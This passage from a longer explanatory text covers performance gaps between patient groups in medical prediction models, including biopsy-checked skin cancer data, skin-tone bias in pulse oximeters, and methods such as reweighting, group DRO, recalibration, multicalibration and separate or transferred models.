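These doubts matter because surgeons tend to offer knee replacements to patients with worse X-rays. If surgeons required a high score from the model instead of a high grade, along with severe pain, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody in the study had surgery because of the model, so the results do not show whether these patients would benefit. Until a trial does, the score is a reason to examine a painful knee more carefully, for instance with a better scan.

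### Skin cancer labels checked by biopsy

Developers of skin cancer models often ask dermatologists to label photographs as benign or malignant, but a biopsy, in which a laboratory examines a piece of the tissue, is more reliable. For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford clinics, all with biopsy results. They matched patients with dark skin to patients with light skin as closely as they could by diagnosis, age, sex and photograph date.

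Three existing models had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on earlier data but 0.56 to 0.67 on the new photographs. All three did worse on dark skin.

| Model | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | AUC after fine-tuning, light skin | AUC after fine-tuning, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | Not tried | Not tried |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

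On dark skin, DeepDerm did no better than random guessing and found 23% of cancers, compared with 69% on light skin. A training method designed to make models fairer did not reduce this gap. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller set of new examples) closed the gap for both models the researchers could modify, and it also improved performance on light skin.

Dermatologists also made more mistakes on dark skin. Three of them judged the photographs without seeing the biopsy results, and their majority vote caught 72% of cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. The paper reports this difference as highly significant, but with only about 50 cancers in each group, it could easily be due to chance. The difference for common diseases alone, 93% versus 62%, is stronger evidence. If these votes had been used as training labels, about four in ten cancers on dark skin would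 have been labeled harmless.

The fine-tuning experiment added images of darker skin and biopsy labels together, so its results cannot separate their effects. Before fine-tuning, HAM 10000 had the highest overall AUC but still had a large gap. Its training data had biopsy confirmation for every cancer but came mostly from White patients, which suggests that good labels alone were not enough. Alloula and colleagues' 2025 experiments, which included skin images, showed that increasing a group's share of the images is not always enough either.

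The photographs also come from a narrow set of patients. Doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so the collection contains an unusually high share of ambiguous lesions. Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned and tested the models on photographs from the same clinics, so a clinic with different cameras or patients might not see the same improvement.

### Errors that begin in the device

A performance gap can start with an inaccurate measurement, before anyone labels the data. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger. Blood carrying oxygen absorbs less red light, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin that carries oxygen, from how much light gets through with each pulse. According to *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models*, standard devices often overestimate saturation by 2% to 4% in people with darker skin. A patient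 whose true level is 88% may therefore have a reading of 91%, and a model that uses the reading will treat that patient as healthier than they are.

*Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports an experiment on live pigs that helps to explain why. In pigmented skin, the red-light signal changed less when oxygen levels changed, so the device's output also changed less. Subtracting a fixed amount from every dark-skinned patient's reading would not correct this, because the error grows as oxygen falls.

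The same fault can cause a wrong diagnosis. Doctors measure the severity of sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep, partly by counting how often oxygen drops by at least 4%. If an oximeter registers only three quarters of each drop, a true drop of 5 points appears as 3.75 and does not count. Azarbarzin and colleagues looked for this effect in two large American studies (*Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients*, 2026). They used airflow to identify interruptions in breathing, then checked how many met the 4% rule. The share was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one study and 20% lower in the other.

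When the researchers scored severity by heart-rate response instead, they found no comparable difference. The heart-rate score was also associated with later heart disease or death among Black participants, while the oxygen-based scores were not significantly associated with either. This suggests the oxygen measurement is the problem, although the groups' interruptions might differ in length or depth. A model trained on the standard severity score would learn the device's error as if it were a fact about patients. Azarbarzin opposes separate diagnostic thresholds by race and wants measurements that are accurate for everyone.

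Engineers are working on pulse oximeters that are less affected by skin color. In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) attribute the bias to light sources that emit a range of wavelengths, and calculate that single-wavelength sources could minimize the risk of missing low oxygen. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* supports this with a small clinical test. As oxygen fell, readings from ordinary devices diverged between people with dark and light skin, while readings from a laser prototype hardly differed. The prototype is not approved for clinical use.

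Regulation has moved slowly. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review describes an analysis of the agency's public summaries of the devices it cleared for sale. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin color, though some manufacturers may have tested diverse participants without saying so. MedTech Dive reports that the agency first warned about the devices' accuracy in 2021. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) contains stricter draft recommendations.

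According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the FDA's draft recommendations on pulse oximeters ask for more participants and for two assessments of their skin, one by eye on a color scale and one by instrument. The FDA expects that some current devices already meet the new criteria, and it plans to review their new labels within 30 days. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that Michael Lipnick and other doctors welcomed the draft but warned that it could cause unintended harm without changes. They noted that the first reports of the problem were nearly 40 years old. The recommendations are not binding, and they were still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing them is on the agency's second-tier list for fiscal year 2027.

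Manufacturers are already marketing devices as fairer. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the new sensor's typical error is 1.6% across diverse skin tones. A buyer should ask for separate results by skin tone, because a pooled figure can hide a gap. If 90% of the people tested had a typical error of 1% and the other 10% had one of about 4%, the pooled figure would still be 1.6%.

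Buying new oximeters does not correct a hospital's old readings. The hospital can compare those readings with blood samples taken at about the same time, where such samples exist, or leave the readings out of the model. It should also record which device produced each new reading, because a change of equipment could otherwise look like a change in patients' health.

### Which measurement to add

Better measurements cost money and sometimes cause discomfort, so a developer should find out where they would help most. One way is to look for clusters of patients in which the gap between groups is unusually large, as Chen and colleagues did with intensive-care notes. In a test on US census data, their model wrongly predicted a low income for 41% of high-earning women in managerial jobs but only 16% of high-earning men in those jobs. In other jobs, the error rates were 54% for women and 46% for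 men. "Manager" was probably a weaker predictor of pay for women than for men, so a more detailed job title might narrow the gap. In the intensive-care data, error rates among heart patients ranged from 5% to 20% across ethnic groups, so heart tests would be a natural candidate for better measurement.

Next, the developer pilots the new measurement in a sample of patients from the cluster, with enough from each group, to check whether it separates those who have the outcome from those who do not. Everyone in the sample needs the measurement, because if the developer uses only existing results, the sample will consist of patients whose doctors already suspected something.

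A pilot with 200 patients would easily detect a test that splits them into halves with risks of 5% and 55%. It could not reliably detect one that splits them into halves with risks of 25% and 35%, because a difference between 25 and 35 cases could be due to chance.

The pilot should also check that the new measurement is accurate in every group. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* provides a model. Researchers at 24 English intensive care units measured skin tone with an instrument and compared five fingertip oximeters with blood samples, making 11,018 paired measurements in 903 patients. All five devices overestimated low oxygen levels, the ones doctors most need to notice.

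Finally, the developer estimates what the measurement is worth. A test can be informative and still change nothing, if doctors would treat the same patients anyway. One way to calculate its value is net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for unnecessary treatment:

net benefit = patients treated who need it − patients treated who do not × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the risk at which doctors treat. A doctor who treats at a 20% risk accepts four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so the harm of an unnecessary treatment counts a quarter as much as the benefit of a necessary one. Suppose 100 patients all appear to have a 30% risk, and a blood test splits them into two groups of 50 with risks of 5% and 55%.

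| Doctors treat at a risk of | Net benefit without the test | Net benefit with the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 27.8 | 27.8 | 0 |
| 20% | 12.5 | 21.9 | 9.4 |
| 40% | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the risk threshold for treatment is 3%, doctors treat everyone with or without the test, and if it is 60%, they treat no one. At a 20% threshold, the test spares half the patients treatment but misses two or three who need it. If the test costs $50 per patient, the hospital pays about $530 for each unit of net benefit, which it can compare with the cost of recruiting more patients or relabeling old records.

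The developer should repeat this calculation for each group, because a test that works well on average may add little for the patients the model serves worst. If half of those patients cannot get the test because they live far from a laboratory or cannot afford it, the group's expected gain is halved, and the new model also has to work for patients without the test result.

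## Can a shared model be retrained to help one group without harming others?

A hospital that cannot get more patients or better measurements can still change how its model learns from the records it has. Ordinary training minimizes the average error across all patients, so a group that makes up 10% of the training set has only 10% of the influence on that average. Several retraining methods give such a group more influence, but in large comparisons they seldom improved predictions for the worst-served group, and some made predictions worse for everyone. Correcting a group's predicted risks after training has worked better, though it fixes only one kind of error.

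### Giving a group more weight

Reweighting multiplies each patient's error by a weight before averaging the errors. If a group makes up 10% of the training set, a weight of nine for each of its members gives it as much influence as the other 90%. Oversampling has much the same effect because it draws patients from the small group more often during training.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, concentrates on whichever group the model currently serves worst. It uses the loss, which is the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to reduce:

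minimize over all models: maximum over all groups of (average loss in the group)

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes a practical way to focus training on the worst-served group. The method keeps a weight for each group. After each small batch of patients, it multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × its loss), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. The number η sets how fast the weights change. If η is 1 and two groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 0.6 and 0.3, the worse-served group has 57% of the weight after one step and 95% after ten.

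In the earlier example, a test result means a 10% risk for men and a 30% risk for women. The model does not use sex, so it must give everyone with that result the same risk estimate. Men make up 80% of the training patients with that result.

| Training method | Predicted risk | Squared error, men | Squared error, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14% | 0.092 | 0.236 |
| Equal weight for each sex | 20% | 0.100 | 0.220 |
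| Group DRO | 30% | 0.130 | 0.210 |

Group DRO predicts a 30% risk for men, three times their true risk. Women's outcomes are harder to predict, with an irreducible error of 0.21 against 0.09 for men, so women remain the worst-served group and group DRO keeps all the weight on them even when the model can do no better for them. A model that used sex as an input would predict 10% for men and 30% for women, which would correct the predictions for men without making those for women less accurate.

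Flexible models, such as large neural networks, have a different problem. They can fit their training data almost perfectly, which brings the worst group's training loss close to zero and leaves group DRO little to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues saw this with photographs of birds and faces. On faces, worst-group accuracy was 41% with both ordinary training and group DRO. When they stopped training early, before the network had memorized the examples, worst-group accuracy with group DRO reached 88% on faces and 86% on birds. Average accuracy was up to three percentage points lower than with ordinary training stopped early.

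Those gains came from tasks built around shortcuts. Most of the waterbirds appeared against water, for example, and the researchers defined their groups by bird and background together. A hospital could do the same for a known shortcut, such as a chest drain, by making a group of patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain. Groups defined only by sex or ethnicity give the method much less information about where a shortcut fails.

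### Removing group information and fine-tuning

Another approach is to remove information about the patient's group from the model's internal representation. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the group from that representation, while the main model is trained to predict the disease and make the second network fail. This can stop a model from using ethnicity as a shortcut. But if the same test result means different risks for men and women, removing information about sex makes the model assign both the same risk.

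In *Reducing demographic bias in biomedical machine learning for cancer detection*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried a more selective version on a blood test that looks for cancer in chemical marks on DNA. In their data, 11% of the samples from African Americans came from people with cancer, compared with 49% of the other samples. A model could therefore treat a harmless difference between the groups as a sign of cancer. The team compared healthy people from both groups, found patterns that differed by race but much less by disease, and subtracted them from every sample.

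The AUC for African Americans rose from 0.826 to 0.866, a larger improvement than oversampling or adversarial training produced. The data included only 22 African Americans with cancer, and the improvement was significant when the three rounds of testing were combined but not in any single round. In one round, the patterns that the method removed accounted for 39% of the variation in the patterns linked to cancer, so it may also discard useful information.

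Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. In the experiment by Daneshjou and colleagues, fine-tuning on new photographs with biopsy results closed the skin cancer gap. Fine-tuning on records the model has already seen adds no new information. Fine-tuning can also make the model lose some of what it learned about other patients, so the developer has to retest every group.

### Three large comparisons from 2022

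Researchers usually test a new method on one or two datasets, which makes it hard to tell whether a good result is due to the method or to chance. In 2022, three teams compared many methods under the same conditions.

*MEDFAIR* (2022) compared ordinary training with ten alternatives, including oversampling, group DRO and several ways of removing group information. The researchers trained more than 7,000 models on ten datasets, which ranged from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. None of the alternatives significantly beat ordinary training on the AUC of the worst-served group, the gap between groups or overall AUC.

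Some of the ten methods may still help, despite the lack of a significant result. The researchers ranked the eleven methods on each combination of dataset and patient characteristic. With about 20 combinations, a method would have to finish more than three places above ordinary training on average for the difference to be significant. SWAD, which ranked first for the worst-served group, averages many versions of the model from different moments in training and uses no information about groups. It tended to help every group, but sometimes widened the gap between them.

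A simpler change did help. Developers train many versions of a model with different settings and usually keep the one with the best overall result. When *MEDFAIR* instead kept the version with the best AUC for the worst-served group, that group did significantly better, without a significant drop in overall AUC. This requires no new training method, only a separate set of patients large enough to measure each group's AUC.

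*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* compared nine methods on two datasets, with groups defined by ethnicity, sex and age. No method beat simple group balancing on any measure of performance for the worst-served group. Balancing sometimes outperformed both ordinary training and separate models for each group, mainly on AUC.

The same researchers found that wrong labels were one cause of the performance gaps. A radiologist read 1,200 reports that software had labeled "no finding" and agreed with only 64% of the labels. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst. No reweighting could correct this, because giving these patients more weight would also give more weight to their wrong labels.

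In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used patient records instead of images. They predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions for 212,140 patients at Stanford, and deaths for about 52,000 patients in two intensive-care databases. They compared ordinary training to balanced sampling, separate models for each group, five versions of group DRO, and selecting the model that performed best for the worst-served group.

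No method beat ordinary training for predicting readmissions, and for deaths in intensive care, ordinary training was the best method for every group. Elsewhere, other methods sometimes did better, but the gains were small and mostly in calibration. In the model of deaths at Stanford, balanced sampling roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients, which had been only 0.65 percentage points. Group DRO by age improved calibration slightly for patients over 75 but made predictions worse for younger ones. Choosing the version with the best worst-group AUC had helped in *MEDFAIR*, but here it did not raise the worst group's AUC, and it increased the overall calibration error.

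Pfohl and colleagues conclude that developers who want better predictions for a group will probably need more of its patients or more informative measurements. They concede that, because their datasets were large, they may have missed benefits that appear in small ones. A more recent paper on a model of prolonged opioid use, *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, is consistent with their conclusion. Ordinary retraining raised the model's overall AUC, but large gaps remained for patients with severe illnesses or earlier opioid use.

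All three comparisons used models that are small by current standards. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that pretraining, which means first training a model on a very large general dataset, may help when a group has few patients. Pretraining alone has not removed the gaps. The pretrained chest X-ray model that Yang and colleagues tested in 2025 still had larger gaps in missed disease than radiologists did, and the newer, larger model in Gulamali and colleagues' experiment left a wider gap on some diagnoses. Neither result shows whether reweighting or group DRO would improve such a model further. A developer can test this by comparing the pretrained model with and without these methods.

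### Gaps that narrow because results get worse

Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have cancer, and a developer has four models to choose from.

| Model | Cancers missed in group A | Cancers missed in group B | Gap | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Improved for group B | 10 | 22 | 12 | 32 |
| Equalized | 22 | 22 | 0 | 44 |
| Worse for everyone | 35 | 35 | 0 | 70 |

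The second model is best or tied for best for both groups. A developer who looked only at the gap would prefer either of the last two models to it. Compared with the second model, the equalized model finds no additional cancers in group B and misses 12 more in group A.

The last row resembles the results of the chest X-ray comparison. Three of the methods penalized the model during training when it scored equally sick or equally healthy patients differently depending on their group. With all three, increasing the penalty shrank the gaps in sensitivity and false alarms between ethnic groups to zero, but no group gained. Any increase in sensitivity came with more false alarms, and penalties large enough to close the gaps sharply reduced AUC and worsened calibration.

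Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) explain in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* why methods meant to close performance gaps often lower accuracy in flexible image models. Such a model makes almost no errors on its training images, so the gap between groups appears only on new images, where it comes mostly from variance. A penalty calculated on the training images cannot correct that gap, but it can disrupt training. This can make groups more equal by making the model worse, since a model that guesses at random has the same sensitivity in every group. On photographs of faces, existing methods lowered accuracy even for the worst-served group. The team raised that group's accuracy by training on varied synthetic images of whichever group the model served worst on images kept out of training.

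Mittelstadt and colleagues showed that leveling down also occurs with the standard examples for two widely used fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Besides the needless harm to better-served patients, they have three objections to it:

- It fails to show equal concern for everyone affected, and it may stigmatize the group it was meant to help.
- It uses up an opportunity to improve care for people who have long had worse care.
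- It conflicts with many theories of fair distribution, including those that give priority to the worst off and those that aim for everyone to have enough.

They accept the gap as a warning sign. Their objection is to using it as the target when choosing a model.

Their argument covers only losses that help nobody, so a loss that helps someone might still be justified. *MEDFAIR* suggests that equality between groups may matter more in allocating scarce resources, such as intensive-care beds, than in diagnosis. Suppose a hospital has ten scans left, and three of the next ten patients in group A have cancer, compared with two of the next ten in group B. Scanning group B would find one fewer cancer, but the hospital might still choose to do so if group B's cancers are usually found later and kill more often.

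A shared model can create a similar conflict even when nothing is scarce. In the example with men and women, equal weights reduced the error for women by 0.016 and raised it for men by 0.008. Someone who gives priority to the worse-served group could reasonably accept the increase for men, but the developer should first check whether adding another input to the model, in this case sex, would make it unnecessary.

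### Recalibrating a group's risks

A model can rank a group's patients well but underestimate all their risks. Recalibration can correct this. Suppose patients in one group with a predicted risk of 10% actually have a risk of 20%. Their actual odds are 1 to 4, which is 2.25 times the predicted odds of 1 to 9. If the developer multiplies the predicted odds of everyone in the group by 2.25, a predicted risk of 5% becomes 11% and one of 40% becomes 60%.

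Logistic recalibration also allows the risks to spread out or move closer together:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The developer estimates a and b from patients whose outcomes are known, separately for each group if the groups' errors differ. Estimating two numbers per group requires far fewer patients than training a new model. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* tested this method, logistic recalibration, on a model already in use at a New York health system. It improved calibration overall and across patient groups, and generally worked better than only shifting the average predicted risk.

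Recalibration cannot correct a model's poor ranking of patients. In the opening example of ten invented patients, a developer could raise group B's predicted risks until they added up to the two deaths that occurred, but the group's AUC would stay at 0.67, as it does with a new threshold.

Wrong risk levels may also explain an apparent success for group DRO. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that the method reduced the integrated Brier score, an average squared error over time, from 0.367 to 0.197 for Black patients, while predictions became slightly worse for White and Asian patients. But the original model scored 0.287 across all patients, which is worse than the score of about 0.25 from predicting a 50% chance of survival for everyone. Its predicted risks differed from the observed ones by an average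 of 44 percentage points. Ordinary recalibration might have helped Black patients as much and also helped the other groups.

A correction can also overshoot. *The ARIC predictive model reliably predicted risk of type II diabetes* describes a 2012 test of three American diabetes scores in 1,401 people in an Asian population, 7.8% of whom developed the disease over 13 years. The Framingham score predicted 2.0% before recalibration and 16.9% after it. Recalibration brought another score, ARIC, closer to the observed rate, from 9.8% to 8.5%. A developer should therefore check the corrected predictions on patients whose data were not used to make the correction.

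*Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) criticizes researchers who adjust a model's predicted risks without asking why they are wrong. In one example, the Framingham heart disease model predicted too much risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and researchers corrected the numbers without discussing the reason. The reason matters most when the recorded outcomes are unreliable. If 30% of a group has a disease but doctors diagnose only 18%, recalibrating a correct model to the doctors' records would lower its average prediction from 30% to 18%.

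### Calibrating many overlapping groups

Correcting a model for one patient characteristic at a time can miss errors in groups defined by a combination of characteristics. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for every patient. The true risk is 10% for younger women and older men and 30% for older women and younger men, and the four groups are the same size. The model is perfectly calibrated for women, men, younger people and older people, but its prediction is wrong by ten percentage points for every patient.

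Multicalibration deals with this by requiring accurate risks in every listed group, including combinations, and at every level of risk. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It divides each group into bands of predicted risk, such as 0% to 10%.
2. It looks for a band in which the average predicted risk differs from the observed rate by more than a set tolerance.
3. It moves the predictions in that band toward the observed rate.
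4. It checks again, because each patient belongs to several groups and a correction for one can upset another. It stops when every band is within the tolerance.

Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, applied an algorithm of this kind to two established scores. The Pooled Cohort Equations predict heart attacks and strokes, and FRAX predicts fractures. For each score, the team used records from the Israeli health organization Clalit covering more than a million people. They defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

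They measured the ratio of predicted to observed risk in each group, which should be 1. The correction reduced the variance of this ratio across groups by about 99% for the heart score and 95% for the fracture score. Afterward, the middle 60% of groups had ratios between 0.97 and 1.07 for the heart score and between 0.95 and 1.03 for the fracture score. The AUCs rose by less than half a percent, which fits the rule that recalibration hardly affects ranking.

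These are the strongest results for any method that leaves the training data unchanged, but the conditions were favorable. Every group had at least 5,000 people, and *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, points out that the team had no test data from any other population.

Smaller datasets give smaller improvements. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) used 160,016 visits to one Boston hospital and 22,222 visits to a Boston children's hospital to predict which emergency patients would be admitted. It measured the average calibration error across combinations of ethnicity and gender.

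| Correction | Calibration error, first hospital | Calibration error, children's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Ethnicity and gender separately | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Combinations of the two | 0.065 | 0.080 |

The AUC stayed within 0.01 of its original value. The errors that remained on new patients were much larger than the 0.01 tolerance the algorithm used during the correction. Some of this error is probably due to chance, since the smallest ethnic group at the first hospital had only 427 visits.

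Lett and colleagues also retrained the models to reduce the highest rate of missed admissions in any group while keeping overall accuracy high. The average miss rate across groups fell from 14.2% to 12.5% at the first hospital and from 10.8% to 10.2% at the children's hospital. Retraining helped modestly, but precision at the children's hospital fell when the threshold was very high.

The choice of outcome limits both results. At the first hospital, doctors admitted 39% of White patients and 14% of Black patients. Differences in age and illness may explain much of this gap. If doctors also sent home some Black patients who needed admission, a perfectly calibrated model would predict that they should go home.

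### Weighting the data for one group at a time

All these methods keep a single model for everyone. *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPARE, which instead trains a separate model for each group on images from all patients. It weights each image according to the group the model is for.

It first trains one model to diagnose the disease and another to recognize the group. For each image, it then estimates the smallest change that would reverse each model's answer. A small change for the diagnosis means that the case is hard to classify and therefore informative. A small change for the group means that the image resembles those of the target group. SPARE combines the two distances:

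weight = e^(−d), where d = 0.5 × diagnosis distance + 0.5 × group distance

An image from the target group has a group distance of zero, so if its diagnosis distance is 0.4, its weight is 0.82. An image from another group with the same diagnosis distance and a group distance of 2 has a weight of 0.30, so it still contributes, but less.

The researchers had reason to expect that some images from outside a group would improve accuracy for that group. Their collection had 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, covering six skin types from lightest to darkest. For light skin (types 1 to 3), a model trained on types 1 to 4 was 2.1% more accurate than one trained on the full collection. For dark skin, a model trained only on dark skin did worse than one trained only on light skin, probably because the collection has far more photographs of light skin.

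With SPARE, accuracy was 3.7% higher for dark skin and 4.0% higher for light skin than with the best existing methods. Dark skin was the smaller group in this collection, but a shared model had already served it better than light skin. SPARE therefore also helped light skin, the group the shared model had served worse. *MEDFAIR* lists label errors as a potential source of bias in these photographs. The researchers tested SPARE only on skin diseases, in this collection and one other.

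The improvement requires training and maintaining several models, and a clinic must know a patient's skin type to choose the right one. Afrose and Song also build a model for each group from everyone's records, using double prioritized correction.

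## When does a group need its own model?

A model trained only on one group's records can fit that group's patterns, but it usually has far fewer patients to learn from. A group therefore needs its own model only if the shared model fits it so badly that the group gains more from a better fit than it loses from having less data. Small groups rarely benefit from a separate model. More promising methods also train on other patients' records, then adapt the model to the group.

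### Fit against sample size

Suppose a developer uses linear regression to predict a measurement, such as blood pressure, from 20 predictors, and the noise that no model could predict has a variance of 1. Estimating the 20 weights from n patients adds about 20/n to the average squared error on new patients, which is the variance part of the model's error.

A shared model trained on 10,000 patients has an extra error of 20/10,000, or 0.002. If 500 of those patients belong to a group, a model trained only on them has an extra error of 20/500, or 0.040. The group therefore benefits from its own model only if the shared model's mismatch with the group adds more than 0.038 to the error. If the group has 2,000 members, the threshold is 0.008.

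The mismatch is the error that comes from using weights that suit other patients to make predictions for the group. If only one weight is wrong for the group, and that weight's predictor has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the other predictors, the mismatch is the square of the difference between the right weight and the shared one.

| Group members among 10,000 patients | Extra error of a separate model | Cost of separation | Difference in one weight that would justify it |
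|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

Giving a small group its own model barely increases the error for the majority. When 500 patients get a separate model, the extra error for the other 9,500 rises from 0.0020 to 0.0021. Nearly all the risk falls on the group that the new model is supposed to help.

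If the developer knows which predictor works differently in the group, they can give the group its own weight for that predictor in the shared model and keep the other 19 weights in common. For a group of 500, this adds about 1/500, or 0.002, instead of 0.038.

The 20/n rule holds for ordinary linear regression when patients greatly outnumber predictors. Neural networks have no equally simple rule, so their developers have to compare the two models on new patients from the group.

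### Why group membership as an input may not be enough

A shared model can also use the patient's group as an input. In a simple model, this raises or lowers the predicted risk of everyone in the group but does not change how a test result affects the prediction. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. Suppose high values of a test always mean disease in the majority and health in the minority. A single linear classifier cannot be right more than half the time in both groups, even with the patient's group as an input. Decoupled classifiers, one trained for each group, would make no errors.

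A large enough decision tree could learn the reversal on its own, because it can split patients by group first and then use the test differently for each group. Dwork and colleagues prove that trees of limited size can still have the same trade-off between groups as linear models.

Combinations of characteristics cause a similar problem. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) describes 101 imaginary patients, 50 of whom are ill.

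| Patients | Number ill | Errors without sex and age | Errors with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 young women | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 25 young men | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 25 older women | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 27 older men | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that doesn't use sex or age does best by predicting that everyone is healthy, which is wrong for 50 patients. A linear model that uses both can add one amount to the risk for being young and another for being female. To flag the young men and the older women but not the older men, both amounts must be large. Young women get both amounts, so the model flags all of them too. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but all 24 are in young women, for whom the simpler model made no errors. Separate models for the four groups, or an extra term for being both young and female, would remove these errors.

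### Borrowing data from other groups

A developer building a model for one group can give other groups' records partial weight. Dwork and colleagues count each patient from outside the group as a fraction θ of a patient. If θ is 0, the group has a separate model, and if θ is 1, its model is the same as the shared one. The developer tries several values and keeps the one that works best on group members whose records were not used for training.

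They also derive a guarantee on the group's error, which is best at θ = 0 once the number of patients in the group reaches

(2/Δ²) × log(2C/δ)

Here Δ is the most that one classifier's advantage over another can differ between the groups, C is the number of possible classifiers, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With a million classifiers, a δ of 0.05 and a Δ of 0.1, records from outside the group stop being useful once the group has about 3,500 patients. If the groups are twice as similar (Δ = 0.05), the threshold is about 14,000. Below the threshold, the best θ is between 0 and 1. These figures are for the worst case, so real groups may need fewer patients.

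Dwork and colleagues tested the method on more than 40 public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature to define the groups. It reduced error on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. Without borrowing, separate models did much worse on several datasets than a shared model that used the group as an input. Because the groups were arbitrary, the test is weak evidence of how often the method would help women or an ethnic minority.

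The method also lets developers decide how to weigh the groups against each other. It trains several classifiers for each group, then chooses the combination with the lowest score on a stated objective. One possible objective for two groups with error rates e₁ and e₂ is:

(1 − λ)(e₁ + e₂) + λ|e₁ − e₂|

The number λ sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one combination has error rates of 0.10 and 0.20, and another has 0.20 in both groups. With λ = 0.25, the scores are 0.25 and 0.30, so the developer would choose the first. With λ = 0.75, they are 0.15 and 0.10, so the developer would choose the second, even though it raises one group's error rate without lowering the other's. Dwork and colleagues show that λ must be at most 0.5 to rule out such leveling down.

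Another way to borrow data is to train a model on a large group and then adapt it to a small one. Gao and Cui (2020), in *Deep transfer learning for reducing health care disparities*, tried this on genetic and protein data from tumors. They set up 224 tasks, such as predicting whether a patient with a certain cancer would survive for three years. African Americans typically made up 12% of the patients. They trained some neural networks on European Americans and African Americans together, some on each group separately, and some on European Americans before adapting them to African Americans.

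| Training method | Mean AUC, European Americans | Mean AUC, African Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Separate models | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Trained on European Americans, then adapted | Not applicable | 0.69 |

Separate models were much worse for African Americans, and adaptation was slightly better than a shared model. The improvement of 0.02 was statistically significant, but the test treated the 224 tasks as independent, although many used the same patients.

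Gao and Cui also report that adaptation reduced 125 of the 142 gaps larger than 0.05. That figure overstates the benefit, because they calculated each original gap from the average of the shared and separate models. Adaptation therefore only had to outperform the average of a reasonable model and a poor one.

The median correlation between the weights of logistic regressions fitted to each group was only 0.04, which has been cited as evidence that the groups' patterns differ. But some tasks had as few as ten African American patients and about 200 inputs. Weights estimated from so few people would be almost unrelated even if the patterns were identical.

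In artificial data, the shared model had a performance gap between groups only when they differed in both size and pattern. Separate models had a gap whenever one group was smaller. When the groups were the same size, no method had a significant gap, which Gao and Cui take as a reason to recruit more minority patients. But a shared model without a gap can still be equally wrong for both groups.

### Copying one group's rare outcomes

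Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, tune a model for one group by giving extra weight to its members who have the outcome that is rare in the data. For Black patients in intensive care, where most people survive, their method works as follows:

1. The developer copies the records of Black patients who died and adds them to the full training set. Repeating this up to 19 times gives 20 training sets, including the original.
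2. The developer trains a model on each set.
3. The developer recalibrates each model and sets its threshold using patients from all groups, because a small group may have too few patients for this step.
4. From the three models with the highest balanced accuracy, the developer keeps the one with the largest area under the precision-recall curve for Black patients.

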